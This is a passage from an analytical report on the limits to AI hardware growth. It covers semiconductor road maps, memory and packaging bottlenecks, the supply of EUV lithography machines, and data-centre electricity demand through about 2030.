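Imec's road map implies a similar pace for density. Logic chips consist of standard cells, small blocks whose area is proportional to the distance between gates multiplied by the height of the cell. From N2 in 2026 to A3 in 2038, imec expects the gate distance to fall from 48 to 39 nanometres and the height from 132 to 50. Density would then rise by a factor of

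(48 × 132) ÷ (39 × 50) ≈ 3.2,

which is a doubling about every seven years. Nearly all of this comes from shorter cells, because the gate distance sticks at about 42 nanometres from around 2030 until the mid-2030s. Cells can't get much shorter unless manufacturers stack the two types of transistor, so the later part of the plan depends heavily on CFETs.

Finer printing will help with the wires. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. ASML's new High-NA EUV machines use the same wavelength as earlier EUV machines but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the narrowest line from 13 to about 8 nanometres. Older machines need several exposures to print patterns this fine.

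The new machines cost about $400 million each, and TSMC will not use them for volume production until 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. With a mask of the usual size, they print only half the usual area at once, which is a drawback for AI chips because these are often as large as current machines can print. The area is halved because the optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. TSMC plans to solve this with masks twice as long, which it hopes to use in production by 2033.

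### Memory cells and the cost of a transistor

New nodes don't shrink every part of a chip equally. Processors keep the data they need most in static memory (SRAM), where each cell usually uses six transistors to store one bit. Random differences between those transistors can make a cell lose its bit, and they matter more as the transistors shrink. TSMC's densest cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at the 5-nanometre node in 2020 and was the same size at 2 nanometres. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* cites a press report that TSMC is aiming for less than 0.017 with A14. If that figure is right, cells will have shrunk by about a fifth in eight years.

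This limits how much the whole chip can shrink. Memory took up 44% of the area of Google's second TPU, according to Hennessy's *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (2026). If everything on such a chip except the memory shrank by half, the chip would still have 72% of its original area.

The cost of a transistor has also nearly stopped falling. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, gives these estimates relative to the 12-nanometre node:

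| Node | Price of a wafer | Area of the same circuit | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Constantin therefore seems to have dated the end of falling costs too early, at 2011. On these figures, the cost halved between 12 nanometres, which TSMC introduced in 2017, and 3 nanometres in 2022. At the old pace it would have fallen by more than four-fifths. Most of the drop came at 7 nanometres, and the step from 5 to 3 saved only 4%. The estimates are rough. Multiplying the first two columns gives 0.37 for the 3-nanometre node instead of 0.50, perhaps because real chips contain memory and other circuits that shrink less than the logic.

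The price of a wafer also includes TSMC's profit. In the third quarter of 2026 the company's gross margin was 66%, so production costs were only about a third of what customers paid. Competition from a serious rival could lower the price of transistors without any technical progress.

### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between the speed of arithmetic and the speed of memory the "memory wall". Hennessy's figures for Google's chips show how it has developed:

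| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Bytes per second from memory | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 0.60 × 10¹² | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.90 × 10¹² | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.23 × 10¹² | 224 |
| TPU v5p | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.77 × 10¹² | 166 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.37 × 10¹² | 312 |

Between Google's TPU v2 and v7, arithmetic became 50 times as fast while memory bandwidth grew 12-fold, so a program now has to do four times as many operations on each byte it fetches to keep the chip busy. The gap narrowed with the v5p, however. Nvidia's Rubin, with a bandwidth of 22 × 10¹² bytes per second, needs about 180 16-bit operations per byte, fewer than the H100's 295, but at 8 bits it needs about 800 and the H100 about 600. Designers can choose how to divide their effort between arithmetic and memory, and they have put most of it into arithmetic with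 short numbers.

*Defying Moore* estimates what the wall costs. The researchers divided the running time of a typical language model into a part limited by arithmetic (64%), a part limited by memory bandwidth (26%) and a part limited by delays (10%). They calculated that moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres would speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold and, on one of their assumptions, reduce the delays 2.6-fold. It would do nothing for bandwidth, because designers can attach the same memory at either node. The whole program would then run

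1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

times as fast, although the traditional expectation for three nodes is eightfold. Even if arithmetic and delays took no time at all, the gain would stay below fourfold. The researchers tested the method on two generations of Nvidia chips. It predicted gains of 1.8 to 2.4 times on six standard AI programs, and the measured gains were 1.2 to 2.2, so the method may be slightly too generous to smaller transistors.

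*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing memory and arithmetic in the same stack, which would also save much of the energy now spent on moving data. The 30 researchers, from universities and companies, set a goal of making AI a thousand times as efficient within ten years. Hardware alone can't reach that goal, because a thousandfold gain would take more than twenty years at present rates and would exceed the CMOS ceiling. The researchers count on more efficient AI models for part of the gain.

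### Larger packages and stacked chips

If chips improve slowly per square millimetre, manufacturers can still put more silicon in each package. A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 858 square millimetres at once, called a reticle. Advanced packaging joins several dies of that size. TSMC now makes 5.5-reticle packages, and Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that over 98% of them work. TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory. It expects SoW-X, a 40-reticle system that takes up most of a wafer, in 2029.

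Together with denser chips and stacking, larger packages could raise the number of processor transistors per package up to 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, according to an account of TSMC's projections on SemiWiki. That would be faster than Moore's law ever was. Memory bandwidth per package would rise 34-fold, so bandwidth per transistor would fall by about 30%. But a package with ten processor dies also needs ten dies' worth of wafer, electricity and cooling. Larger packages mainly reduce the distance that data has to travel, so they improve the figures per package much more than they lower the cost of computing.

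Stacking shortens the distances further. TSMC's SoIC method bonds one finished die on top of another, allowing up to 56 times as many connections per unit area as placing dies side by side. AMD has sold processors with extra memory stacked this way since 2022, and TSMC plans to offer two stacked A14 dies in 2029. Imec proposes dividing a processor into layers, each made with the cheapest suitable process, so that only the dense logic needs the newest node. This would help with SRAM, which gains little from new nodes.

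Heat limits how much logic engineers can stack. Suppose that n identical layers each give off heat q, that each adds a thermal resistance r, and that a cooler sits on top. The heat from the bottom layer has to pass through all the others, which are adding heat of their own, so the bottom layer is hotter than the cooler by

r × q × n(n + 1)/2.

Two layers triple the temperature difference, and ten multiply it by 55. To limit the heating, designers can put the hottest layer next to the cooler, cool the stack from both sides or run the chips more slowly. In 2025, Imec simulated memory stacked directly on a GPU. Without countermeasures, the GPU reached about 140°C, compared with about 70°C when the memory was beside it. A combination of measures brought it down to about 71°C, but one of them, halving the GPU's clock speed, made AI training steps 28% slower. Memory is a fairly good candidate for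 stacking because it gives off less heat than a processor. Several layers of busy processors would be much harder to cool.

### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

Road maps list planned technologies. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, instead extended past trends until they reached a physical limit. The model has two parts, both based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. One part predicts a GPU's speed from its number of cores (small arithmetic units) and its process size, the nominal size in the name of its node:

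log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm).

The other part predicts how those two features change. The number of cores had grown about 29% a year, and the process size had shrunk about 14% a year. Epoch AI assumed that transistors could not shrink below 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and would probably stop shrinking between that size and 3 nanometres. After that, designers could still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until a core became too small to work well. The GPU with the fewest transistors per core in the data had 600,000 per core.

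Epoch AI ran the model a thousand times with different limits. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and performance stops rising in 2033. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

The model's formula for speed is still fairly accurate. For an H100, with 16,896 cores and a 4-nanometre process, it predicts a 32-bit speed of 5.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, and the actual speed is 6.7 × 10¹³. Chips have also reached the predicted range, with AMD's MI300X at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 and Rubin at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. But from the H100 to Rubin, speed rose only 1.9-fold in four years, while the model's trend for top GPUs would have given 2.8-fold. Rubin has two large dies, each no faster at 32-bit work than the H100's single die.

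Over the same four years, however, the 8-bit speed of AI chips rose nearly ninefold, because Nvidia used its additional transistors for matrix units that process short numbers. Epoch AI had left matrix units and three-dimensional stacking out of its model. AI developers could therefore infer very little from a plateau in 32-bit speed.

The assumed minimum size is a weaker point of Epoch AI's model, which used process size as a stand-in for the real dimensions of transistors because the two had moved together in the past. But imec's road map passes the 0.7-nanometre node in about 2033 and continues to 0.2, with gates still roughly 40 nanometres apart. Node names no longer track physical dimensions, so the size of an atom doesn't limit how small they can get. The model's median date of 2030 could still turn out about right, though for reasons it didn't include, since imec expects the distance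 between gates to stop shrinking then.

The model's estimate of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar at the plateau is also far too high to rely on. A GPU that does 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 10²² in three years, so it would have to cost about a dollar to reach even the low end of that range.

### How past road maps held up

TSMC has mostly kept its dates for new nodes. N2 went into volume production in late 2025, as planned, and A14 has been scheduled for 2028 since TSMC announced it. A16 slipped from 2026 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026). Packaging dates have been less reliable. In 2025 TSMC planned volume production of SoW-X for 2027, but a year later it expected the system in 2029.

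Imec's long-range dates have moved much more. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* reported that the 2022 road map put the A2 node in 2036. A later version, described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, gave 2039, and the current one gives 2041, so the node is now 15 years away, compared with 14 in 2022. The date for CFETs moved from 2033 to 2036 within about six months in 2026.

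Road maps have also been too pessimistic. The last edition of the industry's joint road map, from 2015, suggested that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). Manufacturers kept shrinking them, but the forecast was nearly right about the economics, since the move from 5 to 3 nanometres made transistors only 4% cheaper. The road map's successor predicted in 2022 that dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028, and imec now expects roughly the same for the distance between gates.

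TSMC's record differs from imec's because a new node now takes five to seven years to go from development to large-scale production, as TSMC's chairman said in TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). The nodes TSMC promises for 2028 and 2029 were therefore well under way when it announced them. TSMC has an interest in making them sound attractive, and it chooses the test circuits behind its percentages. But its customers spend years and large sums designing for a node, and would notice if it came late or performed badly. Nobody has yet designed a product for imec's A2, and imec's road map is better read as a research plan whose order of technologies is more reliable than its dates.

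Neither organisation publishes what a transistor will cost on its future nodes. A chip made on A14 could be denser and more efficient than one made on N2 and still provide no more computing per dollar.

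## What supply-chain accounts show about chips, memory and lithography

Road maps don't show how many chips factories will be able to make. To find the step that limits output, analysts trace finished chips back to their parts. Epoch AI does this for the AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It estimates how many of each type the companies sold, works out how much silicon, memory and packaging each one needed, and divides each total by the world's supply of that input. Because factories use the parts before the chips are sold, Epoch AI counts silicon wafers about ten weeks before the sale and memory and packaging about eight weeks before. It also adds chips Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

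Estimating the world's supply takes some detective work too. TSMC publishes its revenue from each process node but not the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.0 billion from 3-nanometre wafers, at roughly $20,000 each by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips, so world output was

$8.0 billion ÷ $20,000 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 445,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. The packaging figures are less certain because TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity and Epoch AI has to rely on analysts' reports.

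Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers (3- to 5-nanometre nodes). Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and network equipment. A designer can therefore get more logic wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but has to wait for new production lines to get more packaging or HBM, which is why packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025.

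Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them. This is better evidence of a shortage than the four designers' high share of HBM supply. Epoch AI measures that supply by sales, and HBM is used almost only in AI chips, so the four designers would have bought most of it even in a glut.

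The bottleneck has moved from packaging to memory as suppliers expanded. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then almost doubled that capacity within a year, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month, and the designers' share fell to 80 to 85%. By then HBM had become the tighter constraint. US export controls had stopped most HBM sales to China, which had been a major buyer, but the American designers' demand grew so fast that they still used nearly all of the supply.

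Packaging may be a problem again. In March, the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described the packaging shortage as easing. Four months later, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would make average capacity for the year about 1.6 times that of 2025. For AI computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold, each packaging wafer would have to carry about 1.6 times as much computing as before. That looks feasible, since Rubin does 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the GB300.

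### The memory shortage

HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025. Given the uncertainty in HBM prices, the share could have been 48 to 56% at the start and 60 to 67% at the end, so the rise is probably real. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in its older H200.

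Components made up only about a quarter of the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounting for roughly $30 billion. If HBM doubled in price and chip designers passed on only the extra cost, AI chips would cost about 15% more. Higher memory prices would therefore hold AI companies back much less than a memory shortage.

The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building factories. Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that they started again only after prices had risen. A memory factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

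The memory makers expect the shortage to last longer than that. In July 2026 Samsung said the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would persist through 2028 (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). In October SK Hynix warned that it could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

Samsung and SK Hynix have an interest in forecasting a shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Samsung was moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, and SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. These contracts are better evidence than the forecasts because buyers have committed themselves, but they provide little information about 2030.

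*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that some investors worry record spending on data centres will push the memory market back into oversupply. SK Hynix's new site at Yongin could add to the supply from 2028. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, also raises the risk of overcapacity. By October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half since the middle of the year, even though its latest quarterly operating profit was a record 83 trillion won ($62 billion), about 80% of revenue.

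Profits that high normally lead companies to build a lot of capacity, but SK Hynix planned to spend about 40 trillion won on it in all of 2026, less than half of that one quarter's profit. That is restrained for a company that expects four more years of shortage, and it makes a glut in 2028 somewhat less likely.

The memory shortage will very probably last through 2027, unless demand collapses, because the factories that could end it won't be ready. After that, the outcome depends mainly on AI spending. A memory glut caused by new factories will make AI chips cheaper, but if falling AI budgets cause the glut, low memory prices will result from a slowdown that has already started.

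### TSMC's factories

Logic wafers became scarcer in 2026 because the main designers of AI chips moved to the same process node at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, previously used mainly for phone and PC chips. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they leave out the 5-nanometre wafers on which most AI chips of 2025 were made and include the conventional processors and network chips in AI data centres. They do show that designers can't get many more wafers by outbidding other customers. Raising AI's share from 60% to 86% gives it 43% more wafers without new factories, but going from 86% to 100% would give it only 16% more.

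TSMC can't quickly add capacity because it has no spare clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. A new factory takes two to three years to build. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), three more 3-nanometre factories are due to begin volume production, one in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. It also planned to start raising output at five 2-nanometre factories during 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

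In July TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, of which 70 to 80% will go to advanced process nodes. The company said it was building 13 factories in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging "over the next several years", and raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. It gave no timetable for the new Arizona factories. In October it raised its forecast of sales growth for 2026 to 44% but left the capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

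TSMC plans for less than its customers ask for. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Each AI company can honestly expect to win a large share of the market, but the expected shares can add up to more than the whole. TSMC also checks that data-centre buildings are progressing so that its chips won't end up in storage. This caution protects the company from idle factories, but if the customers turn out to be right, the shortage will continue and TSMC will need years to correct the mistake.

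A newcomer could in principle fill the gap. Elon Musk has proposed a factory called Terafab that would make a million wafers a month, about three and a half times the rate at which the world produced 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean rooms in a year or two but doubts that he could quickly develop a manufacturing process. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* mentions a partnership between Tesla and Intel on the project. Intel already has manufacturing processes, which may help, but Wei says a customer needs about five years to adopt a new technology and bring it to high volume. Terafab is therefore unlikely to add much to the supply of AI chips before 2030.

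### How many AI chips the EUV machines can print

Even a company with unlimited clean rooms would need ASML's EUV machines for advanced logic chips and, increasingly, for memory. Patel used this dependence to estimate the most AI chips that the world could make in 2030. He measured them by the power of the data centres they would fill, and began with one gigawatt of Rubin systems:

1. One gigawatt takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
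2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.
5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines. ASML would deliver about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
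6. If all 700 worked for AI, they could supply 700 ÷ 3.5, or 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

The arithmetic is correct but uses rough inputs, and the number of 3-nanometre wafers looks high. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, and a Rubin chip uses two, so one wafer could provide up to 30 Rubins. If GPUs draw 40% of a site's power and each uses 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt site holds about 200,000 of them, which would take fewer than 7,000 wafers. Faulty dies, conventional processors and network chips must account for much of the difference between this and Patel's figure, but he doesn't itemise it. His firm's article from the same month implies only about six Rubins per wafer, or some 31,000 wafers per gigawatt.

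He also simplified in two ways that he points out himself. Phones and PCs will still need some of the machines, and ASML keeps making its machines faster. It plans to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, for example. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the estimate | New AI chips per year |
|---|---|
| None | 200 GW |
| AI gets only half of the machines | 100 GW |
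| Only machines delivered before 2030 count | about 175 GW |
| ASML raises its output by 30% every year from 2028 | about 240 GW |
| A gigawatt takes 31,000 3-nanometre wafers | about 260 GW |
| Every machine works 50% faster | 300 GW |

Some of these changes would offset one another, so 200 gigawatts is a reasonable central figure, but the true ceiling could easily be half or twice that.

Patel put the data-centre capacity being added in the United States in 2026 at roughly 20 gigawatts, a tenth of the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling by 2030 would require tenfold growth in four years, or 78% a year. If chips also become 34% more energy-efficient each year, computing capacity could grow about 2.4-fold a year (1.78 × 1.34) until 2030, almost the current rate of 2.5-fold. If AI got only half of the machines, the rate would be about twofold. The true room for growth is somewhat smaller, because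 other countries are building data centres too.

Most of that growth would come from taking machines from other uses. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would occupy about 70 machines, roughly a fifth of the 2026 total. Giving AI all the machines would raise its output fivefold, while growth in the number of machines would only double it. Once AI has nearly all of them, its output can grow only as ASML adds machines or makes them faster. A hundred new machines a year would add about 14% to a total of 700. With 34% better efficiency, capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year. So if Patel is roughly right, the supply of EUV machines would start to sharply slow the growth of AI hardware around 2030, when few machines would be left to take from other products.

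In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, confirmed that the company's planned supply of machines for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML had already announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2028 and was looking for ways to add more. In September it had begun building a second large site in Eindhoven. If the 30% applies to Patel's 80 machines for 2027, ASML will build about 104 in 2028, a rate that Patel expected only around 2030. This barely raises the ceiling, because most of the 700 machines either exist already or were in Patel's forecast anyway.

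Fouquet's statement is weaker evidence than it sounds because it compares supply with what customers say they want. Chipmakers who fear a shortage have good reason to order early and in large quantities, and some were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. In July, TSMC said it expected no bottlenecks in its own expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Both companies may be right, since TSMC may have reserved the machines it needs. The shortage would then fall mainly on its rivals and on memory makers.

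The ceiling is also measured in gigawatts, and better chips do more computing with each gigawatt. Memory makers hope to introduce DRAM with many layers of cells around the end of the decade, which would need far fewer EUV passes per bit. Patel's estimate is therefore more useful for showing which machine will be scarce than for predicting how much computing the world will have.

### What higher prices can release

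Counts of parts are based on a fixed set of inputs for each chip and a fixed number of wafers for everyone else. We can therefore use them to identify the next shortage, but not to predict how much it will matter once prices rise and people change what they buy.

Smartphone production is the most obvious source of extra wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. These would be enough for about 3.5 gigawatts, a useful addition to the 20 gigawatts being built, but designers would also need memory for them.

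Memory is harder to redirect. If consumer electronics sales fell by a quarter, the DRAM freed would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 27% of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer sales to fall by only 10 to 15%. Ordinary DRAM had also become about as profitable as HBM, so AI chip designers would have to pay more for HBM before memory makers had a reason to switch.

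According to Patel, ordinary DRAM delivers 20 to 40 times less data per second than the newest HBM along the same length of a chip's edge. A stack of that HBM sends 2,048 bits at a time, 10 billion times a second, or about 2.5 trillion bytes a second. Ordinary DRAM in the same space delivers 64 to 128 billion. Slower AI chips that used ordinary DRAM could still do work that nobody is waiting for, but Patel argues that customers with the most valuable tasks want quick answers and will pay for them.

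AI chips could also come from older factories, since TSMC has a lot of 7-nanometre capacity. Patel is sceptical, noting that Blackwell chips run some large language models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation at 100 tokens a second, and that a 7-nanometre chip would fall further behind. But both generations use nearly the same process node, so the gap came mostly from better chip design and faster links. Patel concedes that designers could bring some of those improvements to chips made in older factories. These chips would use more power, and buyers would want them only if newer ones were very scarce.

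Buyers are already keeping old chips. Patel saw AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s, which cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Companies that would normally retire such chips can keep using them, which eases a shortage of new ones.

AI companies could afford to pay several times the current price for EUV machines, since three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. More money might bring many more machines over five years or more, but not within a year or two, because their mirrors and other parts come from small groups of specialists who take years to train. Patel's forecast of about 100 machines a year partly reflects how little ASML and its suppliers had tried to expand, and they have now begun to try.

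### Taiwan and China

All these estimates assume that Taiwan's factories keep running. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake there could stop most AI chip production at once. The factories also depend on imported fuel. In April 2026, during a conflict in the Middle East, Taiwan's government had secured liquefied natural gas "through at least May". TSMC expected no near-term disruption and held stocks of helium and other gases.

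Factories abroad will reduce this dependence slowly. TSMC introduces its newest process in Taiwan first, because production engineers there work closely with its researchers. It will start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona about five years after it did in Taiwan.

China is building a separate supply chain because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and most HBM. Its factories make 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Patel expects China to build its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production. China is therefore unlikely to ease the world's shortage of advanced chips this decade, but it could become a large supplier in the 2030s.

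## Electricity, construction, money and politics

AI chips can't be used until someone builds a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them. Epoch AI estimates that a site takes about 2.1 years to reach one gigawatt after the first visible work on the land. It dates the start of work from satellite images and permits, and estimates a site's power partly from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI warns that the real cooling capacity could be half or twice its estimate, though the method was almost exactly right in the two cases it could check.

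Builders can work faster if they start with an existing building. xAI (now SpaceXAI) bought a Memphis warehouse for what became Colossus 2 in March 2025, and by late August SemiAnalysis counted enough chillers there for about 200 megawatts. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to reach that capacity. Companies can also announce sites long before they are running. Of the eight sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme that Epoch AI was tracking in June 2026, only the one in Abilene, Texas, had computers running.

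From August 2024 to June 2026, the record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record for power grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. Computing per watt at the largest sites therefore rose about 43% a year, close to the rate at which chips improved.

Colossus 2, the largest site now, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google's Goodnight and then QTS Cedar Rapids are due to become the largest in late 2027, shortly before Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana overtakes them. Hyperion is the largest known site planned for the next few years. Ostrovsky gives a power capacity of 1.7 gigawatts for the first phase of a Meta site due in early 2028, which is evidently Hyperion. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every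 seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100e in November 2026, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million implies a doubling time of nearly eleven months. Growth in the size of single sites is likely to slow, because a much larger site would probably have to be under construction already to open by early 2028. This isn't certain, since Epoch AI tracks only about 44% of the world's AI computing.

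### How much electricity AI will use

AI computers drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York state uses at its peak. The most widely used projections come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The averages in the table are these annual totals divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple, and Our World in Data notes that they would then use as much as all other data centres combined.

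| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres worldwide, average use | 55 GW | 108 GW |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres worldwide, average use | about 18 GW | about 54 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | US capacity for AI | 5 GW | over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US AI data centres if the trend continues | not given | 100 GW |

The third row is a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which Modern Power Systems reported. Capacity is always higher than average use, because operators fill new buildings gradually and rarely run everything at full power. Even so, the IEA expects AI worldwide to use about as much electricity in 2030 as the other forecasts expect in the United States alone.

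The IEA's projection implies a sharp slowdown in the growth of computing capacity. If electricity use at AI data centres triples in five years and chips become 34% more efficient each year, the computing capacity in use will grow 13-fold by 2030, or about 1.7-fold a year. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

The IEA's projection looks low, since consumption at AI data centres grew 50% in 2025, twice the yearly rate that the IEA now expects. Patel's estimate of 20 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity added in 2026 is more than half the increase that the IEA projects for AI worldwide over five years. The IEA kept its forecast close to the previous year's because it expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold back construction, but it thinks growth could be faster after 2030.

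### Whether power will be the tightest limit

Before a large data centre can connect, the grid operator has to study whether the grid's lines and transformers can carry the extra load, and often has to build new ones. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists grid connections, transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines as bottlenecks on a timescale of two to six years. It also lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks.

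CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else. There is a good deal of evidence that the grid is short of power. Works in Progress reports that the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, and that PJM, which runs the largest US grid, could not buy as much future generating capacity as it wanted in 2025. Companies have asked to connect tens of gigawatts of load in Texas but have received approval for only a little over one, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin*. These requests exaggerate the need, though, because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build in only one.

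Other analysts expect AI companies to bypass the grid by generating their own power. Their best argument is that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $610 million a year, or $3 billion over five years, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of power would raise the site's five-year cost by only 6%.

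Waiting for power is much more expensive. Alphabet says that servers and networking make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure and generally last six years. On those figures, a finished one-gigawatt site without power would lose about $450 million in equipment value each month, equal to nearly nine months of electricity costs. It therefore makes sense to pay a lot for generators that arrive early.

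Most of these generators burn natural gas. The IEA calculates that a site without a grid connection has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. At $3 billion per gigawatt of gas plant, the extra capacity would add at most about $2 billion to the cost of a $50 billion site. Getting the turbines is harder than paying for them, because orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are already struggling to keep up.

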